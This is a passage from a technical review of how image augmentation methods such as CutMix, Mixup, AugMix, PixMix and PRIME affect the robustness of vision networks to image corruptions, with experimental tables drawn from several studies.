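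*The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares networks trained with and without CutMix to label every pixel of a street scene. CutMix hardly changed their accuracy, even in fog, but it made them more uncertain where their predictions were wrong. The comparison did not vary the border of the pasted patch.

Testing softened rectangles on individual corruptions could also distinguish the two hypotheses. An improvement mainly on pixelation and JPEG compression would support the clue hypothesis, and one mainly on noise would support the fine-detail hypothesis. The CIFAR version of ImageNet-C-bar offers a further check because it includes checkerboard and "lines" corruptions, according to Wang and colleagues' survey of corruption robustness.

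## Diversity, realism and similarity to the test corruptions

Patch borders seem to explain only a small part of the gap between CutMix and Mixup on corrupted images. They can't explain why AugMix usually does better than Mixup, since neither method creates them. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute AugMix's robustness partly to training images that are varied but still realistic. Mintun and colleagues suggest instead that AugMix is robust because its images happen to resemble the test corruptions. Their explanation has more direct evidence and fits more of the results for Mixup and CutMix, although they did not measure the resemblance for either method.

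### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, turned realism and variety into two numbers. Affinity measures how far an augmentation shifts pictures from what an ordinary network has learned:

affinity = A(m, D′val) − A(m, Dval)

Here m is a network trained without the augmentation, Dval is a set of clean validation pictures, D′val is the same set after the augmentation, and A is accuracy. If the network classifies 90% of the clean pictures correctly and 74% of the rotated ones, rotation has an affinity of −16 points. Corruption benchmarks use the same subtraction to measure robustness.

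Diversity is the average training loss at the end of training on the augmented pictures:

diversity = E[Ltrain]

The reasoning is that more varied pictures are harder to fit, so they leave a higher loss.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10, with ten training runs each, and for 223 on ImageNet, with one run each. Most were single operations, such as a rotation, at different strengths and probabilities. Neither measure predicted accuracy well alone. For example, Cutout with 16-pixel squares had an affinity below −15 points on CIFAR-10 but raised accuracy by more than two points. The two measures together predicted accuracy much better. Accuracy rose with affinity among augmentations of similar diversity, and generally rose with diversity among those of similar affinity.

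Variety also mattered in a test by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues. When they altered each training image once and reused that version throughout training, almost every augmentation gave lower accuracy than training without augmentation.

They did not test CutMix. On their CIFAR-10 chart, Mixup has a higher affinity than AutoAugment and RandAugment, but neither affinity nor diversity suits Mixup well. The affinity formula assumes that an altered picture keeps its label. Mixed labels also inflate diversity, because the loss cannot reach zero when a label is 70% cat and 30% dog. With α = 1 on CIFAR-10, a network that predicted every mixed label perfectly would have an average loss of about 0.45. CutMix would have the same minimum, however varied its pictures were.

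A more basic limitation is that affinity and diversity predict accuracy on clean pictures, so they may help explain why CutMix improves clean accuracy but can't by themselves explain why it fails to improve corruption robustness. Even with a perfect prediction of clean error, we could not have ranked the networks in the PixMix comparison by robustness.

*DivAug* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) later measured diversity by how far the network's predictions for several altered copies of a picture spread around their average. This measure needs no labels and correlated strongly with the gain in test accuracy, but again on ordinary test pictures. AugMix's consistency loss penalizes something close to this spread, so AugMix trains on varied pictures while pushing the network to give them all the same answer.

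### Manifold intrusion and long chains of operations

The case for realism rests on a problem that Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, named manifold intrusion. They call the set of all pictures that belong to some class the data manifold. Most blends of two pictures lie outside it. Intrusion happens when a blend lies inside it and looks like a real example of a class that its label doesn't include. For instance, an even blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can look like an 8, but Mixup labels it half 1 and half 5. The network cannot fit both this label and the labels of real 8s, so it fits the training data less well.

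CutMix can create a similar conflict. If it pastes a patch of lawn from a dog picture onto a cat picture, the result shows a cat and some extra grass, but part of the label still goes to dog.

It is unclear how often intrusion happens in photographs. *GenLabel* (2022) reports that leaving out the intruding blends made Mixup more accurate on various datasets from the public OpenML collection. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) measures how close mixed CIFAR-100 examples come to real pictures of other classes, using a ResNet-18's internal features. The average distance was between 0.45 and 0.47 for Mixup and four related methods, which did not include CutMix. The paper suggests that real pictures fill so little of the feature space that most blends fall in the gaps between classes. If so, intrusion is probably rare and would not explain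 differences between these methods.

Hendrycks and colleagues extend the idea of intrusion to images that are altered without being mixed with another image. For example, a strong colour change can make a bird look like a different species. They argue that long chains of operations make an image drift off the manifold, so AugMix blends short chains instead. They also suggest that intrusion may be why adding Mixup to AugMix raised the error on CIFAR-10-C.

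*What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) reports that the length of the augmentation chain and the weight of the original image in the blend control most of the drift. But when Hendrycks and colleagues varied AugMix's settings on ImageNet, the mean corruption error (mCE) did not change substantially, which suggests that careful control of drift is not essential.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for keeping augmented pictures close to their originals. If training pictures fill a small region around each original, the network learns a low loss throughout that region. Yoo and Yoon show that its loss then also stays low when its weights change slightly, and they use this to derive a tighter bound on its error under unfamiliar conditions. On CIFAR-100, many AugMix pictures lay close to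 their originals, as did fewer PixMix pictures and almost none from two methods that use another network to redraw or distort pictures.

Yoo and Yoon did not include Mixup or CutMix, but we can estimate how far each method moves a picture. Let D be the distance between two pictures, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Mixup moves the first picture by (1 − λ)D. CutMix replaces a share 1 − λ of the pixels, which moves the picture by about √(1 − λ)·D. At λ = 0.75, the distance is 0.25D for Mixup and about 0.5D for CutMix. If every λ is equally likely, 10% of Mixup pictures lie within 0.1D of the first picture, compared with about 1% of CutMix pictures.

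This account correctly predicts that Mixup makes networks more robust than CutMix does. However, the theory assumes unchanged labels and requires pictures in every direction around the original, whereas Mixup moves only towards other training pictures. Ranking methods by closeness also wrongly puts AugMix ahead of PixMix. PixMix places fewer pictures near the originals on ImageNet too, yet its mCE was 5.2 points lower than AugMix's in the PixMix comparison.

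### Robustness from unrealistic pictures

Some plainly unrealistic training images improve robustness, including PixMix's fractals and those in Stylized ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the styles of paintings. Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ordinary and stylized images, with and without AugMix.

| Training | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.9 | 80.6 |
| Stylized pictures | 27.2 | 73.3 |
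| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 |
| AugMix and stylized pictures | 25.2 | 64.9 |

Adding stylized pictures to AugMix lowered the mCE by 3.5 points but raised the clean error by 2.8 points. Less realistic pictures thus made the network more robust while reducing its clean accuracy.

In 2025, Siedel and colleagues found that training on less realistic pictures could improve both clean accuracy and corruption robustness. They trained networks partly on generated pictures and measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average features of two sets of pictures and how those features vary. A lower FID means that the generated pictures are more like real ones. For CIFAR-100, the generated pictures had an FID of 3.3, and repainting half of them in random styles raised it to 13.1. Yet when 70% of the training pictures were generated, clean accuracy and robustness both peaked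 with 40% to 50% of the generated pictures repainted.

They suggest that generated pictures have subtly wrong textures, and that random textures keep the network from learning those errors. The result may therefore not apply to real photographs, but it does show that a standard realism score can be a poor guide to which pictures are useful for training. The peak at an intermediate share also suggests that too much repainting is harmful, at least on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet, however, networks trained only on generated pictures were most robust when every picture was repainted.

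In *PRIME*, Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) varied the strength of the alterations. Like AugMix, PRIME blends altered copies of a picture, but it makes them with three broad families of random changes: filters, smooth warps and colour changes. As they made these changes stronger, accuracy on corrupted pictures rose while clean accuracy fell. Past a certain strength, both declined slightly. Realism therefore seems to matter more for clean accuracy than for corruption robustness. A network can benefit from quite unnatural pictures as long as the object remains recognizable.

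### Minimal Sample Distance

Mintun and colleagues first trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one type of operation, overlaying several altered copies of each picture as AugMix does. They then tested the networks on motion blur. Shifts, shears and rotations helped considerably, while colour changes did not help. None of the operations is a blur, but overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur. Leaving the test corruptions out of training is therefore not enough to make the test independent of the training.

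To measure such resemblances, they defined the Minimal Sample Distance (MSD). The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a network with only default augmentation and use its last hidden layer to turn each picture into a list of numbers, its features.
2. Apply one particular alteration, such as a 10-degree rotation, to 100 pictures. The average change in their features describes that alteration.
3. Describe a corruption in the same way, averaging over 100 random versions of it at one severity.
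4. Draw 100,000 alterations from the augmentation method and find the one closest to the corruption. Its distance is the MSD.

As a formula, with f for the average change in features, a for an alteration drawn from the method and c for a version of the corruption:

MSD = min ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖

The invented example below uses only two features and three alterations. The corruption shifts the features by (2, 0).

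| Alteration | Shift in features | Distance from the corruption |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 1) | 2.24 |
| Second | (1.8, 0.1) | 0.22 |
| Third | (−1, 0.5) | 3.04 |
| Average of the three | (0.27, 0.53) | 1.81 |

The MSD is 0.22, the distance of the closest alteration. The average shift is much farther away, so judging by it, the method would not seem to prepare the network for this corruption.

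Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum distance because networks can learn from rare examples. They trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reduced the share of noise. The error on noisy pictures stayed low until the training data contained almost no noise. The MSD followed the same pattern, whereas the distance between averages grew steadily.

Mintun and colleagues then tested whether the MSD predicts error. They trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of AugMix's nine operations. For each CIFAR-10-C corruption, they ranked the subsets by MSD and by error and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. It was weak for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression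 (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

These correlations could partly reflect variety, because a subset with more operations is more varied and more likely to contain something close to any given corruption. But single operations had specific effects. Adding solarizing, which creates bright pixels, greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise but hardly changed the distance to motion blur, while adding horizontal shifts did the reverse.

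### Choosing the closest augmentations

Another experiment separates similarity from variety more clearly. In the *Supplemental Material* to their paper, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie drew 100,000 AugMix alterations and sorted them by their distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, treating each corruption and severity equally. They trained networks on fixed subsets of these alterations, without the consistency loss.

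AugMix normally produces about 5 million different alterations during a training run, but about 1,000 randomly chosen ones were enough to match its error on corrupted images, so endless variety is not necessary. Using about 100 of the alterations closest to the test corruptions did better than full AugMix by around one percentage point, while using the farthest ones reduced accuracy by about five points.

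This is consistent with the finding of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues that unchanging pictures are useless. Each of the 1,000 alterations can apply to any training picture, so the network still sees new pictures throughout training. Corruption robustness may also need less variety than clean accuracy does. Modas and colleagues added four fixed PRIME copies of each picture to the CIFAR-10 training set, and the network reached 88.8% accuracy on corrupted pictures, compared with 89.3% when every copy was new.

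All the alterations in the sorted list came from the same AugMix process, so the difference between the closest and the farthest is good evidence that similarity matters. But similarity does not explain the whole improvement. In the AugMix paper, AugMix without the consistency loss had an error almost 14 points lower than plain training, so even if the least similar alterations raised the error by five points, the network would probably still do much better than with plain training.

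### New corruptions to test the explanation

If AugMix works partly because its augmentations resemble the test corruptions, its advantage should shrink on corruptions they don't resemble. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They compared 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions to find those least similar to ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before seeing any augmentation method's results, so they could not have chosen corruptions because AugMix handles them badly.

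The table shows the errors in percent, averaged over five training runs on ImageNet and ten on CIFAR-10.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.1 | 57.7 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 17.0 | 23.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 11.1 | 16.0 |

AugMix's lead over plain training fell from 8.9 to 5.3 points on ImageNet and from 15.9 to 11.1 on CIFAR-10, so it kept 60% to 70% of its advantage. Patch Gaussian, which had matched AugMix on ImageNet-C, kept only 1.1 points of its 8.8-point lead. It adds a single kind of noise to the training images, so they resemble fewer of the corruptions.

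Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from their architecture or from extra data. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, one did about the same, and one slightly worse, so the new sets are not simply harder.

Much of AugMix's remaining lead on ImageNet-C-bar comes from blue noise, where it lowered the error from 68.6% to 43.2%. Without blue noise and checkerboard, AugMix's error was 54.3%, compared with 57.4% for plain training. Mintun and colleagues note that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that their measure may not have captured this similarity.

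Stylized ImageNet's advantage over plain training also shrank, from 5.7 points to 1.9, even though its pictures don't obviously resemble any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mainly helps with fine-grained corruptions, which are less common in the new set.

These results also suggest that diversity helps mostly by making similarity to the test corruptions more likely. A method that produces many kinds of alteration has a better chance of producing one that resembles a corruption nobody anticipated.

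### Blending brings pictures closer to the corruptions

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend blending several copies of a picture to keep it realistic. Blending also makes the pictures more similar to the test corruptions. Modas and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, made 100 altered versions of each, and corrupted each original in all 75 ways. For every corrupted picture, they found the nearest altered version, using the features of a separately trained network to measure distance. The table gives the average distance, multiplied by 1,000, alongside the accuracy of ResNet-18s on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

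| Training | Distance without blending | Distance with blending | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25.4 | – | 49.7 | 88.0 |
| AugMix | 20.6 | 17.5 | 60.7 | 88.7 |
| PRIME | 10.6 | 7.7 | 71.6 | 85.9 |

Blending reduced AugMix's distance to the test corruptions from 20.6 to 17.5. Its improvement to AugMix's robustness on CIFAR could therefore have come from making the images more realistic, making them more like the corruptions, or both. The AugMix experiments can't separate these possibilities.

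PRIME's results support the similarity explanation. Its pictures are about twice as close to the test corruptions as AugMix's, and its network was 10.9 points more accurate on corrupted pictures, despite lower accuracy on clean ones. PRIME's three families of changes also helped with different corruptions. Colour changes alone raised accuracy on noise from 27.3% to 67.4%. PRIME adds no noise, but Modas and colleagues found that blending pictures with random colour changes creates a noise-like grain. Warps alone raised accuracy on blur from 48.6% to 56.2%, but accuracy on noise only from 27.3% to 30.1%.

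Extending AugMix in this way remains common. Yang and colleagues list later methods that mix images altered in style, shape or frequency content, and in 2026 they still describe augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness.

### What the two explanations predict for Mixup and CutMix

Mintun and colleagues applied the MSD to Patch Gaussian, AutoAugment and AugMix, but not to Mixup or CutMix. They note that Mixup can improve robustness, but that its mixed labels make it harder to isolate the effect of the mixed images. That effect should still be measurable by blending or pasting the same partner image into 100 images and averaging the change in their features.

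If variety and realism together determine robustness, AugMix should beat both Mixup and CutMix, because its pictures still show a single object, but it is unclear whether Mixup should beat CutMix. Both draw their partners from the whole training set, so their pictures are similarly varied. CutMix pictures are arguably more realistic up close, since each part is an unaltered piece of a photograph, whereas a Mixup picture shows two transparent objects on top of each other. If local realism were what mattered, CutMix should be more robust than Mixup. *Improving Model Generalization by Agreement of Learned Representations from Data Augmentation* (2021) reports the opposite for ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with various combinations of methods. The most robust networks had all used Mixup, while those trained with CutMix had low clean errors but did poorly on corrupted pictures.

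Similarity to the test corruptions predicts CutMix's results more clearly. CutMix covers part of one photograph with a patch from another, but each pixel keeps its original value, so contrast, sharpness and grain stay natural except at the patch border. Most ImageNet-C corruptions change these properties across the whole picture and leave the object in view. CutMix should therefore help little on ImageNet-C and more when something hides part of the object. This matches its near-zero effect on mCE, its large gains in the occlusion tests and its gain on the checkerboard corruption.

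Mixup changes pixel statistics. Its faded, overlaid pictures resemble the contrast, frost and fog corruptions, on which it made some of its largest gains in the PixMix comparison. Its gain on noise is harder to explain. The second picture covers the object with irrelevant texture, which might act somewhat like noise, but no one seems to have measured how similar the two are. The overlay could also explain why Mixup helped with all ten ImageNet-C-bar corruptions, several of which add a pattern to the picture. Mintun and colleagues chose those corruptions for their distance from ImageNet-C, but these may be no farther from Mixup than ImageNet-C's own corruptions are.

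Similarity to the test corruptions does not explain why CutMix sometimes does worse than plain training. A lack of similarity should leave robustness unchanged, and Mintun and colleagues found that adding many dissimilar alterations usually does little harm. In the networks Erichson and colleagues tested, CutMix did worse most consistently on pixelation and JPEG compression. Those are also two of the three corruptions for which the MSD predicted error poorly, so measuring it for CutMix directly might not explain these results either.

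## Combining the methods in one training run

CutMix may do poorly on corrupted images because mixing two pictures damages a network's robustness, or because it simply doesn't add any. Tests of CutMix alone can't easily separate these explanations, because a plain network has little robustness to lose. If mixing does damage, adding it to a method that makes networks robust should raise the error on corrupted images. If it only fails to help, that error should stay about the same, and the network may perhaps become more accurate on clean images.

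Most published combinations show little or no damage, but a few show a clear loss. Every added method adds regularization, and too much regularization makes a network fit its training data poorly, which raises error on both clean and corrupted images. A loss on corrupted images alone is therefore better evidence that mixing harms robustness in particular.

### CutMix on top of PixMix

In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues added CutMix to PixMix on CIFAR-100. They trained a Wide ResNet for 100 passes through the data. The table gives errors in percent.

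| Training | Clean | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.3 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| CutMix | 20.3 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| PixMix | 20.3 | 30.5 | 36.7 |
| PixMix and CutMix | 19.9 | 30.9 | 35.5 |

PixMix alone lowered the error on CIFAR-100-C by 19.5 points. Adding CutMix reversed only 0.4 points of that improvement, and it lowered the error on the less familiar corruptions of CIFAR-100-C-bar by 1.2 points.

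CutMix changed each of the three errors in the same direction as it had with plain training, but only a quarter to a half as much. These changes may mean little. When Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues varied two of PixMix's own settings, without CutMix, clean error ranged from 19.7% to 20.3% and CIFAR-100-C error from 30.5% to 31.6%. CutMix's effects on these two errors are no larger than those ranges.

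CutMix did improve the network's calibration, lowering the calibration error on CIFAR-100-C from 8.1% to 6.0%. The combined network's confidence therefore matched its accuracy slightly better, although its error rate was about the same.

### ShakeDrop removes most of CutMix's loss

Chun and colleagues measured the largest loss from CutMix in any of these studies, 4.72 points on CIFAR-100-C with a large PyramidNet. When they added ShakeDrop, which adds random noise to a network's internal features during training, the CutMix network's error on corrupted images fell from 49.83% to 43.36%. On ImageNet, it lowered the mCE of a CutMix-trained ResNet-50 from 78.29 to 74.69.

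Those figures show the effect of adding ShakeDrop to CutMix. Comparing the combination with ShakeDrop alone shows how much CutMix helps or hurts a network that already uses ShakeDrop. The table lists both results, with and without label smoothing.

| Other methods used | CIFAR-100-C error without CutMix | With CutMix | ImageNet mCE without CutMix | With CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.11 | 49.83 | 77.55 | 78.29 |
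| ShakeDrop | 44.37 | 43.36 | 74.87 | 74.69 |
| Label smoothing | 46.50 | 51.01 | 74.44 | 76.55 |
| ShakeDrop and label smoothing | 43.74 | 44.99 | 73.10 | 76.14 |

CutMix lost 4.72 points on CIFAR-100-C without ShakeDrop but gained 1.01 points with it. With ShakeDrop, CutMix also lowered the clean error from 15.08% to 13.81%. ShakeDrop alone made the plain network only 0.74 points more robust, so it seems to have corrected something that CutMix training did to this network, rather than adding enough robustness to outweigh the harm.

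Cutout offers a clue to what that was. Its error on CIFAR-100-C was 51.65%, and it stayed high when either ShakeDrop (50.00%) or label smoothing (48.74%) was added alone. With both, it fell to 43.86%, almost the same as for the network that used both without Cutout. CutMix already softens its labels by mixing them, so CutMix with ShakeDrop also combines softened labels with internal noise. In this network, the harm from covering part of a picture nearly disappeared whenever training included both softened labels and internal noise. This pattern rests on a few single runs, and Chun and colleagues did not test why it occurs.

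The ImageNet results fit this pattern less well. ShakeDrop removed CutMix's small loss there, but label smoothing brought it back. With both ShakeDrop and label smoothing in use, CutMix raised the mCE by 3.04 points while the clean error stayed at 21.9%. This is the clearest sign in the ImageNet tests that CutMix can damage robustness without affecting clean accuracy.

The four digital corruptions together account for almost half of that 3.04-point rise. Adding CutMix changed their average CE by +3.71 points with no other method, −1.62 with ShakeDrop, and +5.49 with ShakeDrop and label smoothing. The last change is several times the difference that changing the random seed would typically make on pixelation. CutMix's effect on these corruptions depends strongly on the rest of the training.

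Mixup, by contrast, lowered the error on corrupted images from 44.37% to 40.60% when added to ShakeDrop on CIFAR-100. When added to ShakeDrop and label smoothing together, it lowered the error from 43.74% to 40.32%. Both drops are larger than the 2.30-point drop when Mixup was added to the plain network. Chun and colleagues did not test Mixup with ShakeDrop on ImageNet.

### Mixing two AugMix pictures

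Mixup reduced robustness when Hendrycks and colleagues combined it with AugMix. On CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet had an error of 11.2% with AugMix alone and 13.3% with both methods. But Mixup alone lowered the plain network's error from 26.9% to 22.3%, so the combined result doesn't show that blending two pictures is harmful in general.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest manifold intrusion as the cause, but Mixup may also interfere with the consistency loss. AugMix without that loss had an error of 13.1%, close to the combination's 13.3%, as if Mixup had cancelled the benefit of the loss. With Mixup, AugMix may be altering an image that is already a blend of, say, a cat and a faint dog. A strong alteration could hide the dog, but the consistency loss would still push the network to predict the same share of dog. No one appears to have tested this, and the two figures may be close by coincidence.

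*Puzzle Mix*, a more selective way of mixing two pictures, gave a better result with AugMix. CutMix places its rectangle at random, so it may cover the object in one picture with empty background from the other. Puzzle Mix tries to keep both objects visible in three steps:

1. It measures how strongly the network's loss responds to each region of the two pictures, which shows roughly where the objects are.
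2. It chooses a mask that keeps the more important picture in each region. Every mask value is 0, ½ or 1, so some regions are an even blend. The choice also favours smooth masks and small jumps in pixel values where the two pictures meet.
3. It moves important regions that the mask would hide into places where they remain visible.

*Puzzle Mix* reports an experiment that applied this procedure to pairs of AugMix images, without the consistency loss. The network was a large Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, and the corruption results cover all 19 types.

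| Training | Clean error | Error on CIFAR-100-C | Added by corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.14 | 49.08 | 27.94 |
| Puzzle Mix | 15.95 | 42.46 | 26.51 |
| AugMix, with consistency loss | 20.45 | 32.22 | 11.77 |
| Puzzle Mix on AugMix pictures | 16.50 | 29.91 | 13.41 |

The combination beat AugMix by 3.95 points on clean images and 2.31 on corrupted ones. It makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images because it makes fewer mistakes overall, since corruption adds 1.64 points more to its error than to AugMix's. Most of the 6.62-point gain on corrupted images from Puzzle Mix alone likewise matches its 5.19-point gain on clean ones. Mixing of this kind seems to improve accuracy in a way that carries over to corrupted images, while AugMix protects against the corruption itself.

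The missing consistency loss puts Puzzle Mix at a disadvantage in this comparison. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests on a smaller Wide ResNet, removing that loss from AugMix raised the error on CIFAR-100-C by 3.9 points. If its absence raised the error by a similar amount here, Puzzle Mix more than offset the increase. Puzzle Mix also required less computation, with one extra evaluation of the network per training step instead of two.

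Puzzle Mix's success doesn't show that CutMix is harmless, because the two methods differ in several ways. Puzzle Mix protects the objects, reduces the jumps at the borders and blends some regions. The blending contributes a good deal to its clean accuracy. With mask values of only 0 and 1, which rule out blending, its clean error was 17.39%, hardly better than CutMix's 17.50% on the same network. The comparison of masks did not include corrupted images, so it doesn't show whether blending also affects robustness.

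### Adding mixing to stronger recipes

Siedel and colleagues reported the largest losses from adding Mixup and CutMix to a robust method. They trained on a mixture of real and generated images, repainted some of them in the styles of paintings, and applied TrivialAugment. They then added one or more other methods at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a Wide ResNet. "Corrupted" means the average over all 19 corruptions.

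| Added to the recipe | CIFAR-10 clean | Corrupted | CIFAR-100 clean | Corrupted | TinyImageNet clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup and CutMix | −0.53 | −0.54 | −1.53 | −2.49 | −2.74 | −2.68 |
| Consistency loss | −0.25 | +0.23 | −0.33 | −0.76 | +0.27 | −2.94 |
| Random erasing and noise | −0.21 | +1.03 | −0.48 | +2.23 | −1.27 | −0.76 |

The same pair of methods had helped when Siedel and colleagues added it to plain training. On TinyImageNet, for example, it raised clean accuracy from 61.95% to 68.26% and accuracy on the 15 original corruptions from 24.67% to 30.32%.

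Too much regularization is the most likely reason for the reversal. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, Mixup and CutMix lowered accuracy as much on clean images as on corrupted ones. The drop was clearly larger on corrupted images only for CIFAR-100. Siedel and colleagues observed that their recipe almost eliminates overfitting, which leaves little for another regularizer to correct. They found that the recipe benefits from longer training, but they did not test whether longer training would remove the drop in accuracy from mixing.

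AugMix's consistency loss also lowered accuracy on corrupted TinyImageNet pictures, by 2.94 points, slightly more than Mixup and CutMix did. Few people would conclude from this that the consistency loss damages robustness in general. Random erasing, which like Cutout removes a patch of the picture, coincided with better robustness on both CIFAR sets, but Siedel and colleagues added it along with noise, which may explain most of the improvement.

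They report one result per setting, the best of three runs, so the CIFAR-10 changes of half a point could easily be chance.

Mixing helped again with a weaker starting point. Siedel and colleagues combined TrivialAugment with Noisy Feature Mixup, which blends pairs of images or their internal features and adds noise. On CIFAR-100, this raised clean accuracy from 81.85% to 82.31%, accuracy on the 15 original corruptions from 64.99% to 68.28%, and accuracy on CIFAR-100-C-bar from 58.64% to 62.45%. Part of the gain must come from the noise. Adding random erasing and noise to TrivialAugment, without mixing, gave higher accuracy than Noisy Feature Mixup on the original corruptions (71.16%) but lower accuracy on CIFAR-100-C-bar (61.25%).

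NoisyMix combines Noisy Feature Mixup with AugMix and its consistency loss. When Siedel and colleagues published their study in December 2025, it ranked first for corruption robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. In their rerun, it reached 72.36% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 62.97% for AugMix. A model trained on blended pairs of pictures can therefore be very robust, at least when the training also includes noise. Blending isn't necessary for high robustness, though. Siedel and colleagues' own recipe, which uses neither Mixup nor CutMix, reached 74.9%, compared with 72.78% for NoisyMix, when both were trained for 600 passes.

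These experiments all used small images. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test of Mixup on ImageNet. Early in training, their method, Suppress and Diversify (S&D), keeps the filters in the network's first stage whose outputs change least when a picture is corrupted. It replaces the others with flipped or rearranged copies of the ones it kept. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained for 90 passes through the training data.

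| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| S&D | 74.5 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| S&D and Mixup | 74.9 | 68.1 | 71.1 |

Mixup lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C by 5.0 points with plain training and by 4.3 with S&D. Its gain on ImageNet-C-bar was larger, and most of that gain also remained with S&D. The two methods evidently help in mostly separate ways. S&D changes only the first stage of the network, not the training images, so it probably interferes with Mixup less than another strong augmentation would.

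The amount of regularization already present explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. When mixing still improved clean accuracy, as with PixMix, AugMix (in the Puzzle Mix experiment), ShakeDrop and S&D, error on corrupted images usually fell or hardly changed. When mixing lowered clean accuracy, as in Siedel and colleagues' recipe, it also lowered robustness. The main exception is CutMix, which raised error on corrupted images in several of Chun and colleagues' runs. Too much regularization can't explain those results, because clean error fell or stayed the same.

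### Mixup and CutMix in current recipes

Many current training recipes combine Mixup and CutMix, usually by choosing one at random for each batch of images. Yang and colleagues tested a PyTorch recipe of this kind, which trains for 600 epochs instead of 90 and adds TrivialAugment, random erasing, label smoothing, Mixup with α = 0.2 and CutMix with α = 1, among other changes.

| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy | mCE on ImageNet-C | mCE on ImageNet-C-bar |
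|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| MobileNetV2, older | 71.4 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| MobileNetV2, modern | 72.1 | 86.1 | 82.0 |

With this recipe, a ResNet-50 becomes considerably more robust than with AugMix alone, which had an mCE of 72.8 in the same study. CutMix therefore doesn't prevent a large gain over plain training, but the recipe changes so much at once that we can't tell from these results whether CutMix adds to the gain, reduces it or makes no difference. TrivialAugment alone lowered the ResNet-50's mCE to 70.3, and Mixup alone lowered it to 71.7, both with the short training schedule.

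On MobileNetV2, a much smaller network designed for phones, the modern recipe barely changed the mCE on ImageNet-C, though it improved robustness on ImageNet-C-bar by 4.4 points. Small networks have less capacity to fit heavily altered pictures, so they may benefit less from a recipe with this much regularization.

Vision transformers depend more than ResNets on mixing for their clean accuracy, which helps explain why transformer recipes include it. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) report in *InstructMixup* that Mixup raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, from 76.70% to 80.80%, and CutMix raised it to 79.90%. For a ResNet-50 trained for 100 passes, the gains were only about 0.3 points each. Dropping either method from a transformer's recipe could therefore reduce clean accuracy much more than dropping it from a ResNet's.

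There is less evidence on transformers and corruption. Yang and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes with the recipe from DeiT, a 2020 transformer study. The recipe includes both Mixup and CutMix. The model had an mCE of 76.2, but they did not compare it with the same transformer trained without mixing. Siedel and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B on TinyImageNet with their own recipe, which uses neither method. Accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 54.63% to 61.99%, and clean accuracy rose from 87.86% to 88.46%. So a transformer can gain robustness without mixing during fine-tuning, though this one had already been pretrained on ImageNet.

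Islam and colleagues removed Mixup and CutMix from their training recipe one at a time, but measured only clean accuracy. Their method, InstructMixup, has a generative model edit the important parts of a picture, adds fractal texture, and blends the result back into the same picture, which keeps its label. The full recipe applies InstructMixup, Mixup, CutMix or ResizeMix at random to each training picture. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it reached 82.94% accuracy, which fell to 82.78% without Mixup and 82.66% without CutMix. With a ResNeXt-50, accuracy fell further, from 85.21% to 83.72% without Mixup and 83.09% without CutMix.

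They also report errors for separate Mixup and CutMix networks, both ResNet-50s, on ImageNet pictures with altered backgrounds. The protocol comes from Co-Mixup, an earlier mixing method, and changes only the background around the object, either by adding Gaussian noise or by replacing it with another picture. These alterations are different from the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

| Training | Noise in the background | Replaced background |
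|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29.12 | 41.73 |
| Mixup | 26.29 | 39.41 |
| CutMix | 27.11 | 46.20 |

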